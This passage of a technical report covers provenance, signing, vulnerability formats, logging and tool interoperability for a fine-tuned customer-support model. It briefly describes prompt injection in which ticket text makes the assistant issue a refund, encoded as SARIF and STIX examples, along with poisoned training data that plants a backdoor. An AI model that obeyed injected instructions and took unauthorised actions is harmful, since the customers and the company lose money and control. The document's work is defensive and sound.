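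SLSA's levels suit models less well than ordinary software, because even level 3 does not require a complete list of inputs. In an ordinary build, the main input is source code, which the record identifies separately and a reviewer can read. For a fine-tuned model, the dataset may matter more than the code, but a level 3 record could leave it out. A customer should therefore ask for the dataset's digest as well as the SLSA level.

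Training is also harder to repeat than a software build. An outsider can rebuild some software and check that the result is identical, byte for byte. Two training runs with the same inputs often produce slightly different weights, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order. SLSA does not require repeatable builds, but without them the outsider must rely more on the platform's record.

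When a long training run resumes from a saved checkpoint, the record should also identify that checkpoint as an input. Otherwise, someone could alter the checkpoint between two parts of the run, and both parts could still have accurate level 3 records.

### Which model hubs sign models?

Few hubs sign models so far. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users who have the signature and NVIDIA's certificate can check a model with one command.

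NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the certificate from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A careful user would obtain the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it. The instructions also don't involve a public log that NVIDIA's customers could check for rogue signatures.

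The signature identifies the publisher, who may not have made the model. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. Checking that model against NVIDIA's certificate shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but doesn't show that Meta did.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. The hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. The uploader does no extra work, but users have to trust the hub because it both confirms the uploader's identity and makes the signature. A compromised hub could sign a malicious model in any user's name. Users also can't use the signature to detect changes made before the upload.

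Hugging Face had no feature for signing uploads in late 2025, according to ralphbean, although the OMS project planned to work with Hugging Face to add one. Publishers can still upload their own signature files. Signing is more common for ordinary software, and Sigstore says that repositories including PyPI and Maven Central, which hosts Java libraries, have adopted its attestations.

The support company's base model may therefore have no signature. The company can hash and sign its own copy on the day it downloads the model. This will reveal any later change, but it gives no assurance about the copy that arrived.

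### A signed model and an unsigned dataset

A publisher's signature on the base model would not cover the tickets, which the fine-tuned model also depends on. *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, proposes a format that carries statements about each component through to the systems that depend on it. Every dataset, program, configuration and set of weights has its own record with a version, a digest and a signature. A record for the training run links the data and code to the weights they produced, and another links those weights to the deployed system. If someone finds a flaw in a training library, software can follow the links to every model the library helped produce.

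Suppose the publisher has signed base model b40a, the company has signed the fine-tuned model 7c1e, and nobody has signed ticket dataset e95d. A customer's software confirms the company's signature on 7c1e, then follows the links back to the inputs. It confirms the publisher's signature on b40a but finds no signature for e95d.

Safronov and colleagues require signatures on training datasets, so this record is incomplete. They do not say how to classify a model with one signed and one unsigned input. The safest rule is to treat the fine-tuned model as unverified, because an attacker may need only a few hundred malicious tickets to plant a backdoor, even if the base model is trustworthy.

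The company could complete the record by signing the ticket dataset just before training. Every check would then succeed, although the tickets would be the same. The new signature would show that nobody changed the dataset after the company signed it, but not who wrote the tickets or whether they were malicious. A customer therefore needs to see who signed each input, when they signed it and what they claimed, which a single "verified" label on the final model would hide.

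Safronov and colleagues similarly write that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure". But their comparison with other formats lists poisoning detection as one of TAIBOM's uses, although a digest can detect only changes made after signing. They also understate what SPDX and CycloneDX can do, since both can link a model to its training data. TAIBOM mainly adds a requirement for signatures throughout. They support the comparison by listing features and do not report a test in which TAIBOM caught an attack.

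For datasets too large to hash in full, one proposal is to sign a sample of the data blocks. Suppose the signer hashes a random 1% of the blocks. If an attacker puts 250 malicious documents in separate blocks without knowing which blocks are in the sample, the chance of detection is about 92% (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If all 250 are in one block, the chance falls to 1%. An attacker who can read the list of sampled blocks can avoid them all. It would be safer to hash every block once, sign the complete list of hashes and let each verifier choose a random sample to check.

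Withdrawing a claim is also unsolved in TAIBOM, and Safronov and colleagues leave it to future work. If someone finds poisoned data in the tickets a year later, the links will identify the affected models, but every signature on them will still be valid.

### Releasing weights only to approved hardware

A publisher may also want evidence about the customer. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September as a developer preview. The publisher encrypts the weights and signs the conditions for using them. The customer's processor produces a signed report on the program it is running. A key service checks the report against the conditions and releases the decryption key only if the report meets them.

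The public demonstration runs the key service and the customer's program in one ordinary process, with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key, so it does not test this protection on real hardware. The 91 accompanying checks also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of graphics processors. Passing them shows that the program's logic works but does not establish that a given machine is secure. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel servers.

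Even on real hardware, an attacker who extracts the processor's key could sign a false report, as with attested training runs. The support company has little use for this system with its base model, which anyone can download. The company might use the system for its fine-tuned assistant if a business customer wanted to run the model on the customer's own servers, since the weights may contain details memorised from the tickets.

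## How do tools exchange findings, exploitability judgements and runtime events?

The AI-BOM and its signatures change only when the company releases a new version of the assistant. Every day, however, tools exchange scanner findings, judgements about whether those findings are exploitable in the assistant, and records of runtime events, such as the assistant issuing a refund. Each of these three has its own formats, most of which were designed for ordinary software.

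### Findings: SARIF

SARIF is a JSON format for the findings of static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. The standards body OASIS defines it in *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0* (2019). A SARIF file contains one or more runs, each recording one execution of one tool. A run lists the tool's rules (the kinds of problem it looks for) and its results (the problems it found). Each result refers to a rule and has a message and usually a location.

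Suppose a model scanner checks the base model's folder and finds that a stray pickle file of training settings runs a system command. The finding might look like this, with shortened digests:

```json
{
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "runs": [{
    "tool": { "driver": {
      "name": "ExampleModelScanner",
      "version": "3.2",
      "rules": [{ "id": "PICKLE-EXEC" }]
    }},
    "artifacts": [{
      "location": { "uri": "base/training_args.bin" },
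      "hashes": { "sha-256": "d81c..." }
    }],
    "results": [{
      "ruleId": "PICKLE-EXEC",
      "level": "error",
      "message": { "text": "Imports os.system and calls it" },
      "locations": [{ "physicalLocation": {
        "artifactLocation": { "uri": "base/training_args.bin" },
        "region": { "byteOffset": 412, "byteLength": 38 }
      }}],
      "partialFingerprints": { "fileAndImport/v1": "5e07..." }
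    }]
  }]
}
```

SARIF suits this finding well because it can give a position in bytes as well as by line, and a pickle file has no lines. The digest under `artifacts` ties the finding to one exact file.

The fingerprint helps other software recognise the same problem in a later scan. If the publisher saves the file again, the harmful instruction may move from byte 412 to byte 460, but a fingerprint calculated from the filename and the imported function stays the same. Staff who have already reviewed the finding therefore don't see it reported as new. A fingerprint that included the file's digest would change with every release.

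A successful prompt attack is harder to encode. Suppose that in the company's attack test, one of the 20 prompts made the assistant issue a refund in three of five attempts. The result could look like this:

```json
{
  "ruleId": "INJECTED-REFUND",
  "level": "error",
  "message": { "text": "Text in a ticket triggered a refund" },
  "locations": [{ "logicalLocations": [{
    "fullyQualifiedName": "support-assistant/issue_refund"
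  }]}],
  "occurrenceCount": 3,
  "partialFingerprints": { "attackPrompt/v1": "b2f9..." },
  "properties": {
    "attempts": 5,
    "temperature": 0.7,
    "judge": "confirmed by staff",
    "modelDigest": "7c1e..."
  }
}
```

The example has no file or line to point to, so it uses a logical location, which SARIF provides for named parts of a program such as functions. SARIF allows a result with no location, but a viewer built for source code may not display such a result.

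SARIF has a field for the number of successes but not for the number of attempts. Its schema, in a copy on Hugging Face, defines `occurrenceCount` as the number of times a run observed the same result, which covers the three successes. The company has to put the five attempts under `properties`, along with the temperature, the judge and the model's digest. Other tools will probably ignore these entries, as with private properties in CycloneDX. The conversation fits better, because SARIF has fields for a web request and its response, and a result can also have attachments.

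Comparing runs is also unreliable when an attack succeeds only some of the time. SARIF can mark a result as absent if an earlier run had it and the current one does not. For a pickle file, that normally means somebody removed the problem. But if an attack works 3% of the time and a nightly test tries it five times, the test will record no success on about 86% of nights, and software that compares the runs will report that the problem has gone.

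Merging can also hide results. According to GitHub's *About SARIF output*, results with the same message and main location appear as one by default. This is sensible for code, but if a converter gave every successful attack the message and location in the example above, ten different working prompts would appear as a single finding.

AI-security tools that scan files seem more likely to support SARIF than those that test behaviour. A DagsHub copy of Promptfoo's repository documents SARIF output for its model scanner, ModelAudit. Aguara's *Output formats* shows SARIF output for a scanner of skill files, which contain written instructions for agents. One example finding is an "instruction override attempt" on line 15 of a file, so SARIF can record prompt injection when the malicious text is in a file. Trend Micro lists CSV, JSON, CycloneDX and HTML among the export formats for its attack-testing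 tool, but does not mention SARIF.

Some tools don't fit this pattern. A small tool on PyPI combines code analysis with live model tests and offers SARIF output. Checkmarx's *LLM Risks Scanner* reports a file and line for each risk, which would suit SARIF, but its documented export is a CycloneDX list of the models it found. The support company would probably have to write its own converter for Garak's hit log and choose the property names.

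### Exploitability: VEX

A library scanner that reads the assistant's AI-BOM will report every component with a known flaw, whether or not the assistant uses the faulty part. VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) lets the maker of a product respond. A VEX statement names a product, a vulnerability and one of four statuses. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency, defines the statuses, but the three main formats label them differently:

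| Status | Meaning | OpenVEX | CSAF | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Users need not do anything about this vulnerability | `not_affected` | `known_not_affected` | `not_affected` |
| Affected | The maker recommends action | `affected` | `known_affected` | `exploitable` |
| Fixed | These versions contain a fix | `fixed` | `fixed` | `resolved` |
| Under investigation | The maker does not know yet | `under_investigation` | `under_investigation` | `in_triage` |

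A statement with the status "affected" must also tell users what to do.

OpenSSF's *Signal in the Noise* (2026) compares the VEX formats. Large suppliers use CSAF, a format for complete security advisories. It can express a lot but is hard to produce without special tools. OpenVEX is much simpler, and its statements can go inside signed in-toto attestations. CycloneDX can hold VEX statements in the same file as the bill of materials, and version 2.0 is due to add evidence and a confidence level to them. SPDX 3 can also carry VEX information.

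The OpenVEX project prefers to keep VEX out of the bill of materials. That makes sense because the list of components in a release stays the same, while the status of one flaw may change three times in a week.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious picture can take over a program through the image decoder in a GPU library. The assistant's container includes this library because another package requires it, but the assistant accepts only text. The company first publishes a statement that it is investigating. Two days later, it replaces that with an OpenVEX document like this one:

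```json
{
  "@context": "https://openvex.dev/ns/v0.2.0",
  "@id": "https://example.com/vex/17",
  "author": "Support company security team",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-02T09:00:00Z",
  "version": 2,
  "statements": [{
    "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2026-00000" },
    "products": [{
      "@id": "pkg:oci/support-assistant@sha256%3A91fe...",
      "subcomponents": [{ "@id": "pkg:generic/gpu-images@4.1" }]
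    }],
    "status": "not_affected",
    "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path"
  }]
}
```

A supplier can issue a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement that a flaw does not affect its product, and a customer's scanner can read the statement and stop reporting the flaw. The statement can give a justification from a fixed set of labels, one of which means that the faulty code is present but the product never runs it. *VEX One-Page Summary*, from the US agency NTIA, gives other reasons why a flaw in a component may be harmless in the finished product, such as protections elsewhere in the software.

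The label does not include the company's evidence for it. A search of the assistant's source code could miss a call made by another library, and a record of one day's calls covers only that day's tickets. Deleting the decoder from the container would provide better evidence, and the company would then use the justification for absent code. The statement also applies to only one container image, identified by its digest. If the company later lets customers attach photographs, it will build a new image and have to assess exploitability again.

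A VEX statement is useful only if the reader's software can identify the product in it, which is often difficult. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said at a July forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it (CVE Program, 2026). Olandt recommended package URLs, the `pkg:` identifiers in the example.

Some formats also cannot hold every judgement. The company might use the GPU library in both the assistant and a photo tool, but only the photo tool might be at risk. DevGuard's *CSAF & VEX Standards* explains that its CycloneDX export cannot represent two decisions about the same component, so the export keeps the one with the higher remaining risk. This is safer, but the assistant's customers would see a warning about a risk the company had already ruled out for the assistant.

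The company also cannot count on its own suppliers to publish VEX statements. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes publishing them as a business decision for most suppliers. According to its newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026), the CVE Program is exploring an alternative in a pilot that examines the benefits of supporting VEX-like statements about affected products in the original CVE record.

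### What would "fixed" mean for a model's behaviour?

"Fixed" has a clear meaning for an image decoder, but retraining the assistant might only reduce the success rate of an attack from 3% to 0.1%, and none of the four statuses describes that. Even to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 independent attempts that all failed.

Published records avoid this problem by describing the application. For example, a record on GCVE's *CWE-1427* page describes a flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and developing code, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record lists the affected versions, which are those before 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 in their respective release series. A customer can install one of these three releases and consider the flaw fixed. The fix only has to block this route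 to private issues, even if the language model still follows some injected instructions.

The support company could do the same. If it defines its weakness as "text in a ticket can trigger a refund of any size", a gateway that caps refunds at $50 fixes it. For the broader weakness, "text in a ticket can trigger a refund", the accurate status is "affected", with the cap and a review of repeated refunds as the recommended actions. "Not affected" would be wrong even with a good runtime filter, because the OpenVEX justification for existing protections requires them to prevent the attack, and filters miss some attacks.

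### Do CVE and CWE cover weaknesses in models?

VEX statements usually refer to a CVE number, which identifies one known flaw in one or more products. OpenVEX also accepts other identifiers, including a supplier's own, but outsiders are less likely to recognise those.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should rarely get CVE numbers. A CVE should help users find and fix a particular flaw, whereas any model is open to some adversarial prompts or attempts to extract training data. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, and places the fault with the application that passed the query on. It accepts a possible exception for models that an attacker has backdoored during training, because the resulting weights are a specific file that users can look for and replace.

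The argument is strong for the refund tool, because the company can fix its own application but not language models in general. NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it publishes models, but the CVE Program's working group on AI reached a similar view. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group had drafted guidance on model-loading flaws and prompt injection, and emphasised that most problems arise in applications.

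A November 2026 record about Kiro Web, an Amazon service in which agents write code, shows where the division becomes awkward. The record falls under CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Crafted content could run commands in a customer's development environment if the agent repeated it back to the user. The attack depended on the model, but the record gives examples of models only in its written description, which lists five, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The machine-readable list of affected products contains just Kiro Web, so software that searched it for a model's name would find nothing. This may be right, since the same model could be harmless in another application, but a customer who can choose between models has no structured way to learn that the choice matters.

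CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a companion catalogue of the mistakes that lead to flaws. In its April 2026 version, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. Thirteen are ordinary software mistakes, including the careless loading of untrusted data that makes malicious pickle files dangerous. The other four are specific to AI:

| Number | Weakness |
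|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Poor handling of inputs altered to make a model misrecognise them |
| CWE-1426 | Failure to check what a generative model produces |
| CWE-1427 | Prompts built so that the model confuses a user's text with the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | Model settings that produce too many errors |

None of the 17 describes poisoned training data or a backdoor in the weights. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* explains that the list is short because it is still hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. Even prompt injection fits only partly, since the guidance for its entry, CWE-1427, warns that another entry may suit a jailbreak or an attack hidden in third-party material.

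CWE categories can also be too broad. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) matched flaws in applications built on models to 135 CWE entries. The entry for incorrect authorisation covers both a program that skips a required check by the model and one that accepts the model's verdict when a human has to approve. A developer would fix the first program by adding the model's check and the second by requiring human approval.

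People also sometimes apply the labels wrongly. One of the 32 records under CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, is an IBM flaw from December that lets a user run code as an administrator because of how the system looks up a library. Nothing in its description involves a language model, so anyone who counts prompt-injection flaws by this label should read the records first.

In October, MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) announced a new data format that can link a weakness to phases of AI development. Some of the changes can break software that reads the CWE catalogue, so MITRE also publishes a version in the older format.

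Some suppliers accept reports of problems that NVIDIA would leave out of CVE. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) studied AI companies' policies for vulnerability reports and found that data poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks were each eligible more than 80% of the time, though the counts were small, with seven for data poisoning. A supplier that accepts such a report may fix the problem without creating a public identifier that a VEX statement could use.

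### Events: OpenTelemetry and OCSF

Once the assistant is running, tools also have to exchange records of what it does. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises these records so engineers can follow a request through many programs. It represents each operation as a span, which has a name, start and end times, and a set of fields. Related spans form a trace. For the assistant, one trace might contain a span for the whole reply, one for each model call and one for each tool call.

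OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set the field names. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events from different products, such as login systems and firewalls. The table shows how each could record the refund at 14:02.

| Fact | OpenTelemetry | OCSF |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant used the refund tool | A span named `execute_tool issue_refund` | An API Activity event with `issue_refund` under `api.operation` |
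| It happened at 14:02 | The span's start and end | `time` |
| Which agent did it | `gen_ai.agent.name` on the span for the whole reply | `actor` |
| Which conversation it belonged to | `gen_ai.conversation.id` on the span for the whole reply | `metadata.correlation_uid` |
| Which model asked for it | `gen_ai.request.model` on the span for the model call | `ai_model` |
| The order and the amount | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, off by default | `api.request.data` |
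| Whether it worked | The span's status, with `error.type` after a failure | `status_id` |

*Manual instrumentation*, a guide from Axiom, a company that stores trace data, lists the OpenTelemetry names for agents, conversations and tool spans. OpenTelemetry spreads this information across several spans, so an investigator needs the whole trace. The model field holds a name, so recording the digest of the fine-tuned weights would require a custom field.

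OCSF's separate profile for security controls is the better choice for the refund event because it can record whether a gateway allowed or blocked the refund. Engineers who use OpenTelemetry to study speed and errors often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough for that purpose. But if the company kept a random 10% of traces, it would have a 59% chance of keeping none of five fraudulent refunds. It should keep every refund event, even if it samples other events.

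Both sets of AI fields are fairly new. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI and MCP still had "Development" status in May. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks even the basic model call as in development, although OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, calls the chat conventions mature. Field names still change. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and an alert that searched for the old name would have stopped working without any error.

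OCSF gained its AI fields in version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026. According to Amazon Web Services, the release added an `ai_operation` profile with objects for the model and for a message's context, including the token count and who was speaking. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, written while the next version was in development, describes the profile as also covering retrieval systems and agents.

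### The privacy cost of logging prompts

Logs that include the tickets help investigators, but they put a second copy of customers' personal data in a monitoring system that many engineers can search, and possibly in an outside company's cloud.

An early version of OpenTelemetry's conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that records prompts to let users turn this off, and gave privacy as one of three reasons. OpenObserve says that prompts and responses are now left out by default. A company that keeps the default settings will have, for example, a complete list of refunds but no record of the text that triggered them.

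The support company has a middle option because its tickets already sit in a system with its own access rules. The log entry could contain the ticket's number and a digest of the exact text the model read. An investigator with permission could then open the ticket and confirm that nobody had edited it since. This works less well for web pages, which may change or disappear, so the company would need to keep its own copies for a limited time. A digest also doesn't hide short, predictable text such as a phone number, because anyone who guesses the number can hash the guess and compare it with the digest.

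### Controls and incidents

An auditor may want to know whether the company meets a security requirement, which a tool's findings and events don't show directly. NIST's OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language) expresses these requirements, called controls, in machine-readable form. Suppose one control requires each account to have only the permissions it needs. The company's security plan cites the control's identifier and explains that the gateway caps refunds. An assessor tests the cap, records an observation with a link to the test log, and then adds a finding that marks the control's objective as "satisfied" or "not satisfied". Software can check that every required control has a finding, but a person still has to decide whether a $50 cap is strict enough.

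After an attack, the company may want to warn others. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that a list of vulnerabilities does not explain how attackers exploit them, so defenders also need evidence from real incidents. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), another OASIS format, represents an incident as linked objects, such as a report, an attacker's campaign and the technique used. The object for a technique can include its identifier from MITRE ATLAS:

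```json
{
  "type": "attack-pattern",
  "name": "Refund request hidden in a ticket",
  "external_references": [{
    "source_name": "mitre-atlas",
    "external_id": "AML.T0051.001"
  }]
}
```

AML.T0051.001 is the MITRE ATLAS identifier for indirect prompt injection. A bank might call such an attack "poisoned invoice" in its own report, but if the report includes the identifier, software could still group it with others that do. A match shows only that the attackers used the same kind of technique, which may be very common. Each report should also give the ATLAS version, because ATLAS now changes monthly and MITRE may later split or redefine the technique.

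## What is lost when evidence moves between tools, and how can a pipeline preserve it?

Suppose the support company sends its AI-BOM to a customer. The customer's vulnerability scanner lists every component and reports no known flaws. That result could mean that the components have no known flaws, or that the scanner never looked some of them up.

Interoperability has two levels. At the first, a tool can parse a file's structure and find its fields. At the second, it also interprets those fields the same way as the tool that wrote them.

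### Files that tools can open but misread

Nirmata's *Shadow AI Is the New Shadow IT* (2026) shows the output of a scanner that finds AI agents in source code. The output resembles CycloneDX, but it lists its format as "AIBOM" and a component's type as "ml-model" instead of CycloneDX's "machine-learning-model". Any program that reads JSON can open the file, but one that searches for models by the CycloneDX type name will find none.

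*A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven scanners handled 16 small bills of materials, each written to test one feature. Some tests concerned the CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), an older identifier that combines a vendor, a product and a version. The table shows five of the tests. A silent failure is a wrong result without a useful warning.

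| What the scanner had to do | Correct | Warned | Failed silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in a component with only a package URL | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Find a flaw in a component with only a CPE | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Find a flaw in a component with neither | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hide a flaw that a VEX statement rules out | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Reject a file that breaks the CycloneDX rules | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The scanner FOSSA displayed the component and its CPE but left it out of the search, so a user would have no reason to suspect a gap. Grype and dep-scan, two of the seven successes in the first row, ignored the version inside the package URL and succeeded only after the researchers added it in a separate field.

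Rosso and colleagues chose cases likely to cause trouble, and some makers updated their scanners after hearing the results. The table therefore shows which mistakes occur but not how common they are. Still, the support company should not assume that its VEX statement about the image decoder will stop a customer's scanner from flagging it.

### How far do tools agree about the same software?

Bills of materials from different generators rarely match. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six generators on 3,287 software projects in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*. Every generator filled in all the fields that its format requires, but the average agreement between two generators on which packages a project contains was only 7.8% for C and C++, 10.1% for Python and 12.8% for Java. The required fields mostly describe the document itself, such as the name and version of the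 format, so a file can pass a format check and still contain very little information about the software.

The averages cover a wide range. The closest pair agreed on 64% of Java packages, while several pairs agreed on less than 1%. Part of the disagreement is due to counting, because SPDX lists the main program alongside its dependencies and CycloneDX lists it separately.

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) investigated why the generators' outputs differ by comparing three generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. Their reference was each project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package. All three generators wrote CycloneDX 1.6, so none of the differences came from converting between formats.

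| Generator | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed | JavaScript entries with a digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | 0% |

Syft and Trivy scored poorly on JavaScript mainly because they leave out development packages, which programmers use to build and test a product but do not ship. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the product uses and none of the 4,930 development packages, which gave it 31% coverage. A customer might want exactly that list, but a company worried about an attack on its build system would want the development packages too. The bigger problem is that Syft included development packages in projects that used a different package manager, so a reader cannot assume that it always leaves them out.

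Vulnerability scanners disagree as well. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven scanners on 48 container images, and the totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 vulnerabilities. The closest pair, Trivy and Grype, shared 69% of the findings that either of them reported, and no other pair shared more than 38%. The choice of vulnerability databases best explained the differences. The more databases two tools had in common, the more their results overlapped (a correlation of 0.88).

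*Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) cites a comparison in which Trivy reported 309,022 vulnerabilities and Grype 43,553. The tools agreed much less there than in the study by Churakova and colleagues, possibly because the inputs differed. Churakova and colleagues had both tools scan the images directly, whereas the cited comparison gave them bills of materials.

*SBOMproof* (2025) supports this explanation. Scanners missed known flaws when they read a bill of materials from another maker's generator. The researchers then wrote a program to convert one tool's file to the layout another tool uses, and the scanners found many of the flaws they had missed. Both files were in SPDX format, so the losses came from differences in how the tools use that format.

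These studies covered ordinary software, where package managers supply names and versions. AI-BOM generators have less of this information, so their outputs will probably agree even less.

### Converting between SPDX and CycloneDX

*A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (Mirakhorli, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 84 tools and found 15 (18%) that could convert, merge or compare bills of materials. It also found no one-to-one mapping between CycloneDX and SPDX. Many converters passed data through an intermediate format of their own. Each developer had to decide which fields to treat as equivalent, so two converters could produce different results from the same file.

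*The State of SBOM Tools* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) classified 170 tools, of which 78 handle both SPDX and CycloneDX. Of the 170, 25 (about 15%) can translate files, 9% can merge them and 8% can compare them. "Translate" includes changing the file type within one format, for example from JSON to XML, and 14 of the 25 translators support only one of the two formats, so at most 11 could convert between SPDX and CycloneDX. The study is newer than the one by Mirakhorli and colleagues, but its tool lists date from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about any progress since.

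Toolmakers warn that converting between formats can lose information. TrustSource's *Convert* says that converting from SPDX to CycloneDX can lose licence details, while converting the other way can lose details about vulnerabilities and files. Anchore's *Format Conversion* advises Syft users to keep the file in Syft's own format and make every other version from it. Hermeto's *SBOM* describes a more cautious design, in which the tool uses only the parts of the two formats that map onto each other. This avoids most losses but limits what the tool can record.

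Generating the file separately in each format is not a safe alternative. Wang and colleagues found that the same generator could describe one project differently in SPDX and CycloneDX. For example, gh-sbom uses different data sources for the two formats, and its agreement with Syft on C and C++ packages was 32% in SPDX but 9% in CycloneDX.

### What goes missing

**Identifiers.** Prado and colleagues describe a JavaScript package whose version one generator recorded as 0.1.3, another as a 40-character commit identifier and a third as a download address. All three referred to the same code, but a program comparing the text would count three packages.

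Identifiers can also be lost in conversion. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / CycloneDX/cyclonedx-cli issues and pull requests* includes a user's report that components had no package URL after CycloneDX's command-line tool converted them from SPDX. Most of the scanners that Rosso and colleagues tested could search only by package URL, so they would find no flaws in such a file, and most would give no warning.

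The support company's base model has several possible names, and each is useful for a different question:

| Identifier | Example | Question it answers | When matching fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package URL | `pkg:huggingface/example/open-base-model@4f2a...` | Which published release is this? | Someone republishes the files under another name |
| CPE | Usually none | Does a database list flaws in this product? | Nobody has added the model to the official dictionary |
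| Root digest | b40a | Is this exactly the same folder? | Two people hash the folder with different settings |
| File digest | d81c, for one file | Is this exactly the same file? | Anyone changes the file, for example by quantizing it |

The company should record all the names it has. Digests are best for connecting its own evidence, and package URLs are best for looking up known flaws in public databases.

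**Severity.** SARIF has the levels "error", "warning" and "note", while vulnerability databases commonly use "critical", "high", "medium" and "low". If a converter turns both "critical" and "high" into "error", nobody can recover the difference from the converted file. Ratings from two scanners of the same kind may be fairly comparable. For example, in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026), Grype rated 3.7% of its findings critical and Trivy 3.3%. Attack testers have no shared database of ratings, so one might rate an unauthorised refund critical and another medium. The company should store the original rating with the name of its scale, then apply its own rating when it makes a decision.

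When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty bills of materials, which look the same as those for a program with no dependencies. Converting between formats can create the same ambiguity. SPDX lets a publisher record whether a dataset contains sensitive personal information as "yes", "no" or "no assertion". CycloneDX uses a free-text description instead, so a converter may turn "no assertion" into an empty field, which a reader could mistake for "no".

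**Extensions.** The SARIF result for the refund attack stored the number of attempts under `properties`. If a converter copies only standard fields, the customer learns that the attack succeeded three times but not whether the company tried it five times or 5,000.

**Signatures.** The original signature cannot verify a converted copy, because even tidying the spacing changes the file's digest. Whoever converts the file can sign the copy, but that signature only identifies the converter and doesn't prove that the copy matches the original.

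### One assistant, five stages

The company can avoid most of these losses by keeping every original file, linking the files by digest and converting only copies. The table shows how this applies to the assistant, using the same shortened digests as before: b40a for the base model, e95d for the tickets, 7c1e for the fine-tuned assistant and 91fe for its container.

| Stage | Tools | Evidence to keep | Check before moving on |
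|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data validator and poison screen | A Croissant description of e95d and the screen's own report | The report covers e95d, and staff have reviewed the tickets it flags |
| Supply chain | Model scanner and signing tool | SARIF findings for each file in b40a, and the company's signature on b40a | The scanner could read every file, and no serious finding is open |
| Training | Training platform that signs its records | An in-toto provenance record and a CycloneDX AI-BOM for 7c1e | The record lists b40a and e95d as inputs, and no input that staff have not approved |
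| Deployment | Library scanner, attack tester and policy gate | An SBOM and VEX statements for 91fe, and the attack tester's report on 7c1e | The model passes the gate's rule |
| Monitoring | Gateway, abuse monitor and repeated scans | OCSF refund events that include 7c1e, and any new findings | Every event names an approved model, and new findings reach a person |

The digests let an investigator work backwards. The record of the refund at 14:02 lists 7c1e, the provenance record for 7c1e lists b40a and e95d, and each of those two digests leads to its own scan or screening report.

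A tool that omits digests breaks this chain, as Syft and Trivy did in the tests by Prado and colleagues. A short script can repair it by hashing the input just before the tool runs and storing the result beside the tool's report. For the attack test, the stored record might look like this:

```json
{
  "about": { "model": "7c1e..." },
  "original": { "file": "attack-test.jsonl", "sha256": "44ab..." },
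  "tool": "garak 0.18.0",
  "date": "2026-12-01",
  "copies": [{
    "file": "attack-test.sarif",
    "sha256": "c02f...",
    "converter": "in-house converter 1.1"
  }]
}
```

If a customer asks for SARIF, the company signs this record and sends it with the copy and the original. The customer can read the copy with ordinary tools. If something looks wrong, such as the number of attempts being missing, the customer can check the original and see which converter made the copy.

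### The policy gate

A policy gate is an automatic check that lets an artifact proceed only if the required evidence is present and acceptable. The company's rule for a new model could be as short as this:

```
Admit model M only if:
  1. the release workflow signed M and M's AI-BOM
  2. every licence that the AI-BOM gives for M is Apache-2.0 or MIT,
     and it gives at least one
  3. M's provenance record lists only approved inputs
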